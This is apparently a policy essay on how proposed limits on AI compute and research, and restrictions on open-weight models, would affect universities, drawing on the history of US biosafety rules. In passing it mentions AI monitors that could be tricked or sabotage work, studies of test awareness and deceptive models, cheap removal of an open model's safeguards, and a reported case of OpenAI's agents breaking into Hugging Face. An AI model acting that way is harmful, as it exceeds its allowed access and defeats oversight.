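A limit on computing power does not stop researchers from finding methods that need fewer operations. If better methods keep cutting the operations needed for a given ability to a third each year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use in MIRI's draft agreement, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines. The draft limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100 chips. Governments would have to lower that limit to about five chips after one year, and to less than one after three, to keep these clusters from producing anything more capable than they can today. After four years the limit would be about a fifth of a chip, roughly a high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

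Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that limits on chips would hardly matter. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that governments would probably need some limits on research to hold progress back for more than a few months.

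*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), however, treats limits on algorithmic research as a helpful extension that may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades, though it lists research bans and surveillance of researchers' computers among the possible measures. Whether the delay would last months or decades probably depends a lot on how fast methods would improve if nobody could test them on large machines. The threefold figure comes from years when companies could run such tests. Scher cites evidence that the benefit of several major improvements depends on the scale of training, so researchers confined to small runs might overlook them. Small groups would still find some improvements, and Barnett thinks compute caps would need to be combined with other measures, such as legal frameworks, to control progress in algorithms.

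### What MIRI's draft would ban

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training models outside monitored facilities, manufacturing AI chips and designing better ones. It would therefore affect electrical engineers as well as computer scientists. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, is not restricted if it does not advance general abilities.

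A research office within the international technical body would classify restricted research as either banned or controlled. Controlled research could continue, but governments would monitor it and the office could review it. Researchers could ask the office which class their work belonged to, though the answer might change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could move the boundary immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A doctoral student's topic could therefore be banned halfway through her thesis.

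Governments would also have to prevent anyone from assisting banned research by "funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing" and similar activities. Universities routinely do these things, so a professor who had never trained a model could break the resulting national law by supervising a thesis or teaching a seminar on a banned method.

For training runs above 10^22 operations, the technical body would keep a whitelist of techniques for model design, training algorithms, dividing work among chips, and data selection. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would check the code against the list, and either side could withhold approval.

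The research ban would apply even to training runs too small to need whitelist approval. A student who tested a more efficient training algorithm on a single chip would not need approval for the run, but the research itself could be illegal. For many academics, the ban would matter far more than the compute thresholds.

The ban on decentralised training methods is meant to keep inspections effective. Ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips, so a large run normally takes place in one building that inspectors can find. Some newer methods let distant machines train separately and exchange results only occasionally. If these worked well enough, a developer could spread a forbidden run over hundreds of clusters, each too small to require registration. Volunteers who pool their computers use related methods, and so do hospitals that train a shared model without moving patients'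 records. A group of hospitals building a tool to read scans could probably continue, because its research has a specific application, but a computer scientist improving the underlying method for general use might not be allowed to.

### How inspectors would look for banned research

Scher lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying such rules, without taking a position on which research governments should ban. Eight target secret projects, and twelve target organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities. Five check what chips are doing, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

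Much of the monitoring would apply to people and organisations that Scher calls high-risk. The term includes researchers whose permitted work resembles banned work, as well as those with the skill and resources to do banned work, even if they have done nothing suspicious. An academic who studies why some training methods work better than others could easily qualify.

A researcher would first have to register her plans so that officials or software could screen them. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidents, but it would also make violations harder to excuse, because anyone caught doing banned research would either have been approved by mistake or have evaded the process. He compares the screening to ethics board reviews of experiments on people, and thinks automation could make it much faster. But ethics boards mostly consider what will happen to the volunteers, which is usually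 clear from the plan. A reviewer of AI research would have to predict what other people might do with the results, which Scher admits is inherently difficult.

A researcher would also submit her results before publishing them. American cryptographers once did this under a voluntary scheme, but it would change how people work in a field where they post papers online as soon as they finish them. Many also keep their code public from the start, which Scher says would have to change for high-risk work. A volunteer group like EleutherAI, which grew up around open discussion of unfinished experiments, would have to do such work in private or avoid it.

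Under MIRI's draft, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to work on restricted topics or now work on closely related ones, and could track where they are employed. The researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Still, a Chinese scientist at an American university might be afraid to answer freely if her parents lived in China.

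Some organisations would have full-time auditors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The country has about a hundred power reactors but many more university AI groups, so auditors would probably go to the large companies and perhaps a few big academic centres.

Scher prefers software for routine monitoring of declared organisations. An AI model would read code, experiment logs and research documents, and report to inspectors only whether anything looked like banned research. Outsiders would need proof that this review happened every time. The model would also have to resist attempts to trick it and not sabotage the work.

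False alarms could be a serious problem in universities, where researchers are supposed to try new things. Suppose the software screened 10,000 permitted projects and 20 banned ones in a year, and flagged 2 per cent of the permitted ones and 90 per cent of the banned ones. Inspectors would receive 218 alarms, of which 200 would concern lawful work. These figures are invented, but false alarms can outnumber correct ones whenever a screening test looks for something rare.

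### How much research would stop

Scher informally estimates that effort devoted to frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level under the ban, because criminal penalties and social stigma would deter most researchers and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban. The estimate covers only frontier research, and he gives no figure for lawful work that people might abandon because it looked too similar to banned research.

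A fall of that size would not stop progress. If methods improved in proportion to effort, then at 10 per cent of the present effort the operations needed for a given ability would take about 21 years to fall tenfold, instead of two. But the remaining researchers would probably work on the most promising ideas first, so progress might slow by less. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, for example, the tenfold fall would take between six and seven years. AI systems that do research themselves could shorten that time further. Scher expects them to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect.

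His paper also treats academics as possible violators. Alongside secret state projects and established AI developers, he plans for "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" who may have ideological motives. He expects this group to progress slowly or through a new approach to AI, if at all. That seems a reasonable view of the danger they pose, but a few people working on an unusual idea with ordinary computers would also be the hardest violators to find. His methods for uncovering secret projects include search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, though he concedes that lie detectors haven't been proven reliable for screening.

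Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse such powers to suppress legitimate research or political opponents, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly. He regards protected channels for whistleblowers as among the most useful and least intrusive measures. Universities would find them much easier to accept than monitoring software on every laptop.

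### Separating safety research from capability research

The history of reinforcement learning from human feedback suggests that a ban on making models more capable could also cover some safety research, which makes such a ban harder to accept.

In the usual version of this technique, a model produces two answers to the same request and a person chooses the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns from many such choices to give each answer a score, r. It sets the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is:

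P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that this could work with deep learning, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to let people give AI systems goals that nobody could write as a formula, which is a central problem in safety research. In one demonstration, they used about 900 human choices to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-3, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. On one test, the new model gave truthful and informative answers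 about twice as often as GPT-3. People also preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback was developed as safety research, but it would seem to fall under MIRI's restriction on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed for a capable model, since users preferred a model trained with it to one more than a hundred times larger trained without it. An official reading the 2017 paper, which used the technique to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, could not have known that it would help to produce ChatGPT.

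An official could instead ask whether a method still works in a different field. This test would have caught the technique, which moved from robots to language, but governments would then have restricted one of the main methods companies use to make models refuse dangerous requests.

Other safety work is easier to separate from capabilities research. Testing a model for dangerous skills leaves the model unchanged, and filtering biology out of the training data makes it less capable. Research on how models work internally is harder to separate, because understanding a model may help researchers build a better one. Work on new training methods is the hardest to separate, and solving alignment may well require some new methods.

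Under MIRI's draft, officials could classify such work as controlled and let it continue under monitoring. But the article on restricted research protects specific applications without mentioning safety research, so alignment researchers would depend on the technical body's judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback would presumably be on the whitelist, because every large company already uses it, but a successor would have to qualify for inclusion.

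### Academic freedom and the reply

Since 1940 the American Association of University Professors has held that teachers are entitled to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results". A list of banned topics conflicts with that principle. Officials would also have an incentive to refuse doubtful projects, because people would blame them for approving a dangerous one but would never hear about a discovery that a refusal had prevented. Mistakes might also be hard to correct, because a researcher who thought a banned method was harmless could not do the experiments to prove it, or publish any she had already done.

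Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue that an agreement that limited only computing power would fail. They want the restrictions to be narrow and expect little harm to other fields, though they say the ban may have to be "somewhat broad within AI", which could greatly affect computer science departments.

They also respond to the objection that monitoring researchers would encourage authoritarian government. They argue that if companies keep racing, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. Governments already inspect nuclear facilities and restrict nuclear research, and international control, narrow powers and transparency could limit abuse.

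This reply is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence could arrive soon and might be catastrophic. It also compares research controls with an extreme outcome, so it doesn't really address smaller abuses, such as an official delaying a critic's paper for a year.

Governments could begin with milder measures. Scher and colleagues suggest limits on publication and funding first, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Universities depend so heavily on public grants that a funding rule might stop most academic work on a topic without anyone going to court.

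### Why researchers need open models

Limits on publication would also affect the models that researchers share. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Nearly half of those published from 2023 onwards used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, a third of the papers that used closed models had used at least one that its owner had shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they had used from these companies had been shut down, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

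A university that has downloaded a model's weights can keep them indefinitely. It can run the same version ten years later, examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it for a new purpose. Dong and colleagues found that 54 per cent of papers since 2023 used at least one open-weight model, most often one with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a single chip.

Weights alone do not give researchers everything they need to study a model. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem, a researcher without the training data cannot tell whether the answer was in it. To find out what caused a behaviour, she may need to retrain the model with one thing changed, which also requires the training code. Dunivin (2026) warns in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* against treating open weights as open science, because developers often withhold the training data and code.

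### Duties after release

A licence could make open release impossible without mentioning it. For example, it could require the developer to monitor a model for misuse and withdraw it if officials found a danger. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do both, because it can read requests, close accounts and switch the model off.

Ai2 could do neither with copies of a model that other people had downloaded. Users also modify, combine and rename models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes in a report on Chinese AI that tracing the resulting models is far harder than locating a piece of equipment. MIRI's draft lets people keep using weights already released, because nobody could stop them. A careful lab required to recall its model would therefore keep the weights private or not apply for a licence.

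SB 1047, California's failed 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. After open-source developers objected, legislators limited this duty to copies that the developer still controlled. Open developers could then comply, but the duty no longer protected against copies held by criminals. Regulators could get more from open developers by asking for work before release, such as filtering the training data and testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards.

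### The European exemption for open-source models

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from the technical documentation that other developers must prepare for regulators and for companies that build on their models. To qualify, they must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content.

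The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Training the larger Apertus model took about two-thirds of that, so the Swiss universities' next model could fall outside the exemption.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open source if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to seek separate permission. A university that released a model for research only could therefore get less relief from the open-source exemption than one that allowed any use. Developers can also qualify for the exemption without publishing the training data or code that many researchers need.

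An American licensing law could copy this exemption, but the exemption would not achieve much on its own. The European rule excuses open developers from some paperwork on models they were already free to train, whereas under a licensing law they would need permission to train the model at all.

### The risks of open release

The House Homeland Security Committee gives recent reasons for concern about open models. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Its ability was comparable to Claude Mythos Preview's, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the model was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone can remove its safeguards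 with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committee also cites public reports that an attacker who breached several large South Korean banks this autumn used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

Defenders of open release reply that the relevant risk is how much a model adds to what attackers could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this idea of marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Open weights also let independent researchers find flaws that the developer missed, and let a hospital or bank test its defences without sending confidential data to an outside company. Closed models can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

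A university model like Apertus adds almost no marginal risk, but the Zhipu model may add a great deal, at least until defenders catch up. The argument for openness is therefore strong for most academic models and much weaker for an open model near the frontier. It would also be weaker for academic models if governments managed to keep the strongest open models from spreading, because a university's model might then be the best one available to an attacker.

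### How much academics rely on Chinese models

An American training licence would not apply to Zhipu or Alibaba, whose models are now common in research. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. Dunivin studied 157,446 scientific papers that used language models. In the first half of 2026, Alibaba's Qwen appeared in 62 per cent of the papers that used several model families, almost as often as OpenAI's GPT. Among papers that used only one family, 22 per cent used Qwen and 9 per cent used Meta's Llama.

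Much of the research use of Chinese open-weight models comes from China. Among papers that used only one model family in 2026, about 37 per cent of those with authors at Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, after adjustment for field and date. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9 per cent. Another 18.5 per cent of these papers used a different open-weight model, and about 72 per cent used a closed one. Western scientists who need only one model family therefore seldom depend on Qwen.

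Researchers who compare or modify models depend much more on open models than other researchers do. Interconnects AI, a newsletter on open models, reports that Qwen has become the most common starting point for fine-tuning and that results from Qwen experiments might not carry over to other models. Several safety studies on emergent misalignment and test awareness also used Qwen. In software engineering, *Early Reflections on How Large Language Models are Reshaping Software Engineering Research* (2026) found that 25 per cent of language-model papers written entirely at American institutions used only open models, and another 40 per cent used both open and commercial ones.

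### The House report and what it would mean for universities

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation began in April with letters to companies (Select Committee on the CCP, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that records the models inside a product, and a programme to build American open-weight models.

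These are recommendations, and the chairs' party loses its majority in January. But the executive branch has already taken a narrower step. *US federal agencies are no longer allowed to use DeepSeek* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security order requires federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's tools, and other companies' products built on them, from government systems. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* dates the order to late July, though the department made it public only in October. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) sees a preference for procurement bans like this one over a general prohibition.

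A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would affect only some university research. Universities receive most of their federal research money as grants, which are legally different from contracts. A professor with a grant from the National Science Foundation could still download Qwen, fine-tune it and publish the results, and so could a student with no federal money at all. A team writing software under a contract with the Defense Department would have to replace Qwen and anything derived from it. Compliance could be difficult to check, because a model with an American name may be derived from a Chinese one. Universities that run national laboratories under federal contracts would face the same problem on a larger scale.

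Congress could later extend the ban to grants. The committees compare Chinese models to Huawei equipment, and in 2018 Congress barred federal agencies and grant recipients from spending federal money on such equipment. A similar rule for Chinese models might not cover a free download, since the lab buys nothing, but it would probably cover paid access to a Chinese company's service. Many university lawyers might advise against both.

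A broad ban could also hinder security research. The chairs want systematic evaluations of Chinese models, which requires running the models. If the government hired a university to run these evaluations, the contract would need an exception from the ban.

An American open-weight programme could more than make up for what academics lost, especially if it published training data and code as Ai2 does. But the Sanders-Casar bill would pause training above 10^25 operations, which could prevent the programme's models from matching the best Chinese ones. American academics would then have to use weaker American models or rely even more on Chinese ones.

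## How rules on dangerous biology affected research

No government has licensed AI training yet, so evidence about how a licence would affect research has to come from other fields. Some of the best comes from biology, where American officials have tried for fifty years to stop dangerous experiments without stopping useful ones. Researchers have measured how one set of rules, introduced after the anthrax letters of 2001, affected research.

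### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a bacterium that would copy the gene as it multiplied. They called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer genes among people. Nobody knew, and Berg put off the experiment.

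In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but researchers seem to have respected it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could restart if the precautions matched the estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

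The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory where researchers worked carefully, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest viruses. Riskier experiments also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee, which at first mostly certified that the building met the standard. A revision in 1978 gave the committee many more of the decisions and required some members from outside the university. NIH could impose these rules only as a condition of its grants, and companies complied voluntarily.

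Nobody seems to have counted the papers or careers lost because of the guidelines, but the race to make human insulin in bacteria gives some idea of how they affected research. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the result, repeated the work with a certified carrier and still published that June. A Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert had to borrow a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a British military site, to work with the human gene. After weeks in sealed rooms, the group discovered that it had copied rat DNA by mistake. Meanwhile the start-up Genentech and its partners built the human gene from chemicals, a method that the containment rules for human DNA did not cover, and announced human insulin in September 1978.

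The insulin story suggests delays of weeks or months, not years. It also shows that when a rule depends on the method used, researchers may look for a method that it restricts less. A rule based on the number of training operations would give AI labs a similar reason to look for methods that use fewer operations or that fall outside the count.

Local politics also delayed some research. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped Harvard and MIT from doing the riskier of the permitted experiments. A board of citizens recommended allowing the experiments with a few extra precautions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

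NIH then relaxed its guidelines, starting with the 1978 revision. By the early 1980s, most ordinary experiments needed only the lowest level of containment or were exempt. NIH could relax the rules because biologists had tested the danger directly. In one series of experiments, NIH scientists put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria, then gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The bacteria almost never infected the mice with the virus, although the virus itself infected mice easily.

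No known outbreak has come from this kind of work, but that is only weak evidence that the guidelines prevented one. If the danger was as small as the later experiments suggest, there would probably have been no outbreak without them.

The committees continued after the fear that led to their creation had faded. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH says it wants to extend their work to all biological hazards while "removing red tape for low-risk research". According to NIH's comparison of the current and draft rules (2026), universities must now register their committee and update its membership every year. Under the draft, a university would instead give a written assurance that it will comply, which NIH would have to approve every four years. The draft would also cover naturally occurring agents that cause human disease, whether or not anyone had altered their genes. Public comment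 closed in October.

### Select agents after the anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had training in microbiology and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a collection that supplies laboratories. He gave his home address and faxed a forged letterhead. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse, who recounts the case in *Pathogen Security* (2015), worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and co-chaired the committee that designed the first controls.

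Those controls took effect in 1997 and required anyone who sent or received certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, which the law calls select agents, to register with the CDC. In autumn 2001 somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores, which infected 22 people and killed five of them. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held anthrax, but the CDC's list was probably incomplete, because a laboratory that had neither sent nor received any since 1997 did not have to register.

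Congress closed this gap with two laws. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to possess a biological agent without a justified peaceful purpose. It also barred several groups from handling select agents, including anyone with a serious criminal conviction and citizens of countries that the State Department considers sponsors of terrorism, unless those citizens are US permanent residents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required every laboratory that possessed, used or transferred a select agent to register, secure it and accept inspections. Unlike the NIH guidelines, these laws apply regardless of who funds the research.

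Each person who needs access also needs security clearance. According to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a university official requests access on the person's behalf and obtains an identification number from the Justice Department. The person fills in a form and gives two sets of fingerprints, and the FBI checks them. At the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people had approval.

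At first the same rules applied to every agent on the list. *Trimming tiers* describes how the list grew from 46 agents to 79 by 2008, and how an executive order in 2010 led officials to cut it to 66 and put the most dangerous agents in a top tier. Laboratories with a top-tier agent need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and ongoing checks on whether staff are suitable. Since then officials have added two agents to the top tier and removed none, and they have published no criteria for removing one.

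### What Dias and colleagues measured

In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Beatrice Dias, Leonardo Reyes-Gonzalez, Francisco Veloso and Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University studied the effect of the two laws. They compared the research published before and after 2002 on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients and is not on the list. They excluded papers the rules would not affect, such as reviews of earlier work. For each organism they counted papers, authors, newcomers and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the federal money awarded. They also asked researchers by telephone whether the results matched their experience.

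By most of these measures, research on anthrax and Ebola grew. Scientists published many more papers a year, and new authors entered the field. More institutions took part, and they worked together more. The field saw neither the mass departure of scientists nor the control by a few "gatekeeper" institutions that critics had predicted, according to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act* (2010). The US Army, which has some of the best facilities, collaborated more than before.

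But many of the newcomers did not stay, and *Klebsiella* researchers did not show the same turnover. Some of those who left may have been doctoral students who changed fields after finishing. Joint work with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. This is odd, because the rules on handling would have mattered least for that research.

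The largest change was in the number of papers produced per million dollars, which Morse gives for all three organisms. Dividing these numbers gives the last two columns below.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper | Increase compared with *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times | 3.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
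| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times | – |

Dias and colleagues concluded that the cost of select agent research had risen two- to fivefold. The *Klebsiella* figures show that papers were becoming more expensive anyway, so it seems fairer to attribute about a 1.5- to 4-fold increase to factors specific to select agents.

Research on the regulated pathogens had a funding boom as well as new rules. The budget for bioterrorism research at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases was due to rise from $270 million in 2002 to at least $1.5 billion in 2003, according to The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research*. A laboratory that won a grant in 2003 might not publish until 2006, and money for vaccine trials or secure buildings may never produce many papers. A sudden boom would therefore have lowered the number of papers per dollar even without new rules. *Klebsiella* research had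 no such boom, so it cannot serve as a control for this effect.

Morse mentions other explanations, including the rising price of laboratory animals and universities paying more of their researchers' salaries from grants. The study also covers only two of the dozens of agents on the list, and both were obvious priorities for the new money. Research on a neglected pathogen that came under the same rules without extra funding may have fared much worse.

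Researchers' complaints to the team make it hard to believe that the boom explains everything. Casman described these complaints to Grant in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Some researchers said that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money was going on cameras, guards and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when moving a sample between containers in the same room. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said that in 1998 she waited about a month for clearance to enter a maximum-security laboratory. By 2010 a new colleague needed six to nine months just to start training in a lower-security one. The Army adds its own rules, so university scientists may not have waited as long.

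If an AI licence required security clearance for everyone with access to a model's weights, a university group could easily wait longer for the clearances than for approval of the training run.

### Laboratories that gave up

Some institutions stopped working with select agents. Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues interviewed researchers, safety officers, companies and public health laboratories for *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), and found that security costs and growing administrative work had contributed to these decisions. Other institutions continued but limited the number of staff with access and cut back their programmes for visiting scientists, so fewer people learned the work. Delays also led some researchers to switch to topics that needed no approval.

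Berger and colleagues spoke to too few people to say how common any of this was, and they warn that hardly any figures exist for expertise lost in this way. The study by Dias and colleagues cannot provide them because it counts papers, and that count would still go up if one university closed its anthrax laboratory while another opened a larger one with new federal money.

Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, both prominent microbiologists, have suggested that many curators destroyed their samples rather than register them. Morse replies that officials worked hard to find new homes for unwanted collections, and that some might have disappeared anyway for lack of money. But at least one case of destruction is well documented. Valley fever is a lung disease caused by a fungus that lives in the soil of the American Southwest. John Galgiani, who ran a research centre for it at the University of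 Arizona, relied on hospital laboratories to send him strains from patients. Wilkie's *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* reported that the laboratories found it easier to destroy the samples after the new rules came in. Officials took the fungus off the list in 2012.

Those laboratories had no stake in Galgiani's research, so they stopped helping when helping required even a modest amount of paperwork. Academic AI research depends on similar voluntary help from companies that publish model weights or share training snapshots.

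Prosecutions probably made people more cautious. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, faced prison and heavy fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. In a later survey that Morse cites, many select agent researchers worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. Yet 93 per cent of respondents said that the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the security check on staff the most effective part of the regulations. The survey presumably missed scientists who had already left the field.

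### Did the rules make anyone safer?

Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories sent the government 727 reports of lost or released select agents. None turned out to be a theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had accidentally destroyed the package, which contained the Valley fever fungus. This is a good record, but nobody knows how many thefts the rules prevented, because nobody collected comparable reports before them. Theft was probably rare then too.

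The rules seem likely to stop someone from buying plague by post, as Larry Wayne Harris did. They are weaker against insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory for three decades and would have had no trouble getting access. Counting vials would not reveal theft by an insider, who could remove a trace of bacteria and grow more elsewhere. Several select agents also live in American soil or animals, where a person with some training can find them.

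Registration did not prevent accidents either. In 2014 dozens of CDC staff may have been exposed to live anthrax after a laboratory failed to kill a sample properly. The following year the Army admitted that it had been shipping live anthrax to other laboratories for years, believing it was dead.

The rules also burdened some of the people they were meant to help, such as developers of anthrax vaccines, who need anthrax for their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that stricter licensing of laboratories and staff could impede research on countermeasures and public health, even if it improved security. AI researchers who train deceptive models to study deception would be in much the same position.

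### Gain-of-function research

A gain-of-function experiment gives an organism a new or stronger ability. Many are harmless, but those that make a pathogen deadlier or better at spreading are disputed. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024) traces the dispute to two experiments on bird flu. In 2011 groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. One way to do this is serial passage, in which researchers repeatedly transfer the virus from one infected animal to the next while it adapts. The researchers wanted to help prevent a pandemic by learning which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that an accident could start one.

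In October 2014, after the CDC's anthrax accident and other accidents that summer, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS more harmful or easier to spread through the air among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the director of NIH, said in December 2017 that the pause had halted 21 projects and that NIH had since made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers were adapting the virus to infect mice so that they could test treatments.

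When the pause ended that month, the Department of Health and Human Services began to review proposals that might create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. The funding agency decided which proposals to send, and only a handful reached the reviewers in the first few years. The department approved two bird-flu projects, one of them Kawaoka's, but the public did not learn of this until journalists reported it in 2019. The system therefore placed little burden on most virologists, but it relied on agencies to recognise the danger in projects they wanted to fund.

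No study like that of Dias and colleagues exists for the pause. With only 21 projects, any effect on publications would be hard to distinguish from chance, and NIH's count leaves out anyone the pause deterred.

### The ban of 2025 and 2026

The Covid-19 pandemic made the dispute much more bitter, because some people suspect that the virus came from a laboratory. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for work that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research". Forty projects stopped that year. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment, and some were antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

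The permanent rule followed on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, among them making an agent more harmful, more transmissible or more resistant to treatment, changing which species it can infect, and bringing back an extinct agent. Federal agencies may not fund research that aims at any of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could have serious consequences for society. The policy has no list of pathogens, which it describes as a change from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach".

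Before applying for federal money, every life scientist must now judge whether the project meets this definition and confirm the answer in writing. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the university must analyse its risks and benefits. A new national board then reviews any such project that an agency wants to fund, normally within 90 days, and recommends whether it should go ahead. The board can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists answered no.

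Even after receiving a grant, a scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise such a result, the scientist and the university can lose their federal life-science funding for up to five years. AI labs would face a similar problem under the Sanders-Casar ban on precursor traits.

Most of the burden will probably fall on research that nobody considers dangerous. Berger and colleagues found that estimating the cost of an earlier review policy requires counting every proposal a university reviews, not only the few that need special treatment. A plant biologist can presumably answer the new question in minutes, but the university must still certify the answer, train its staff every year and keep records.

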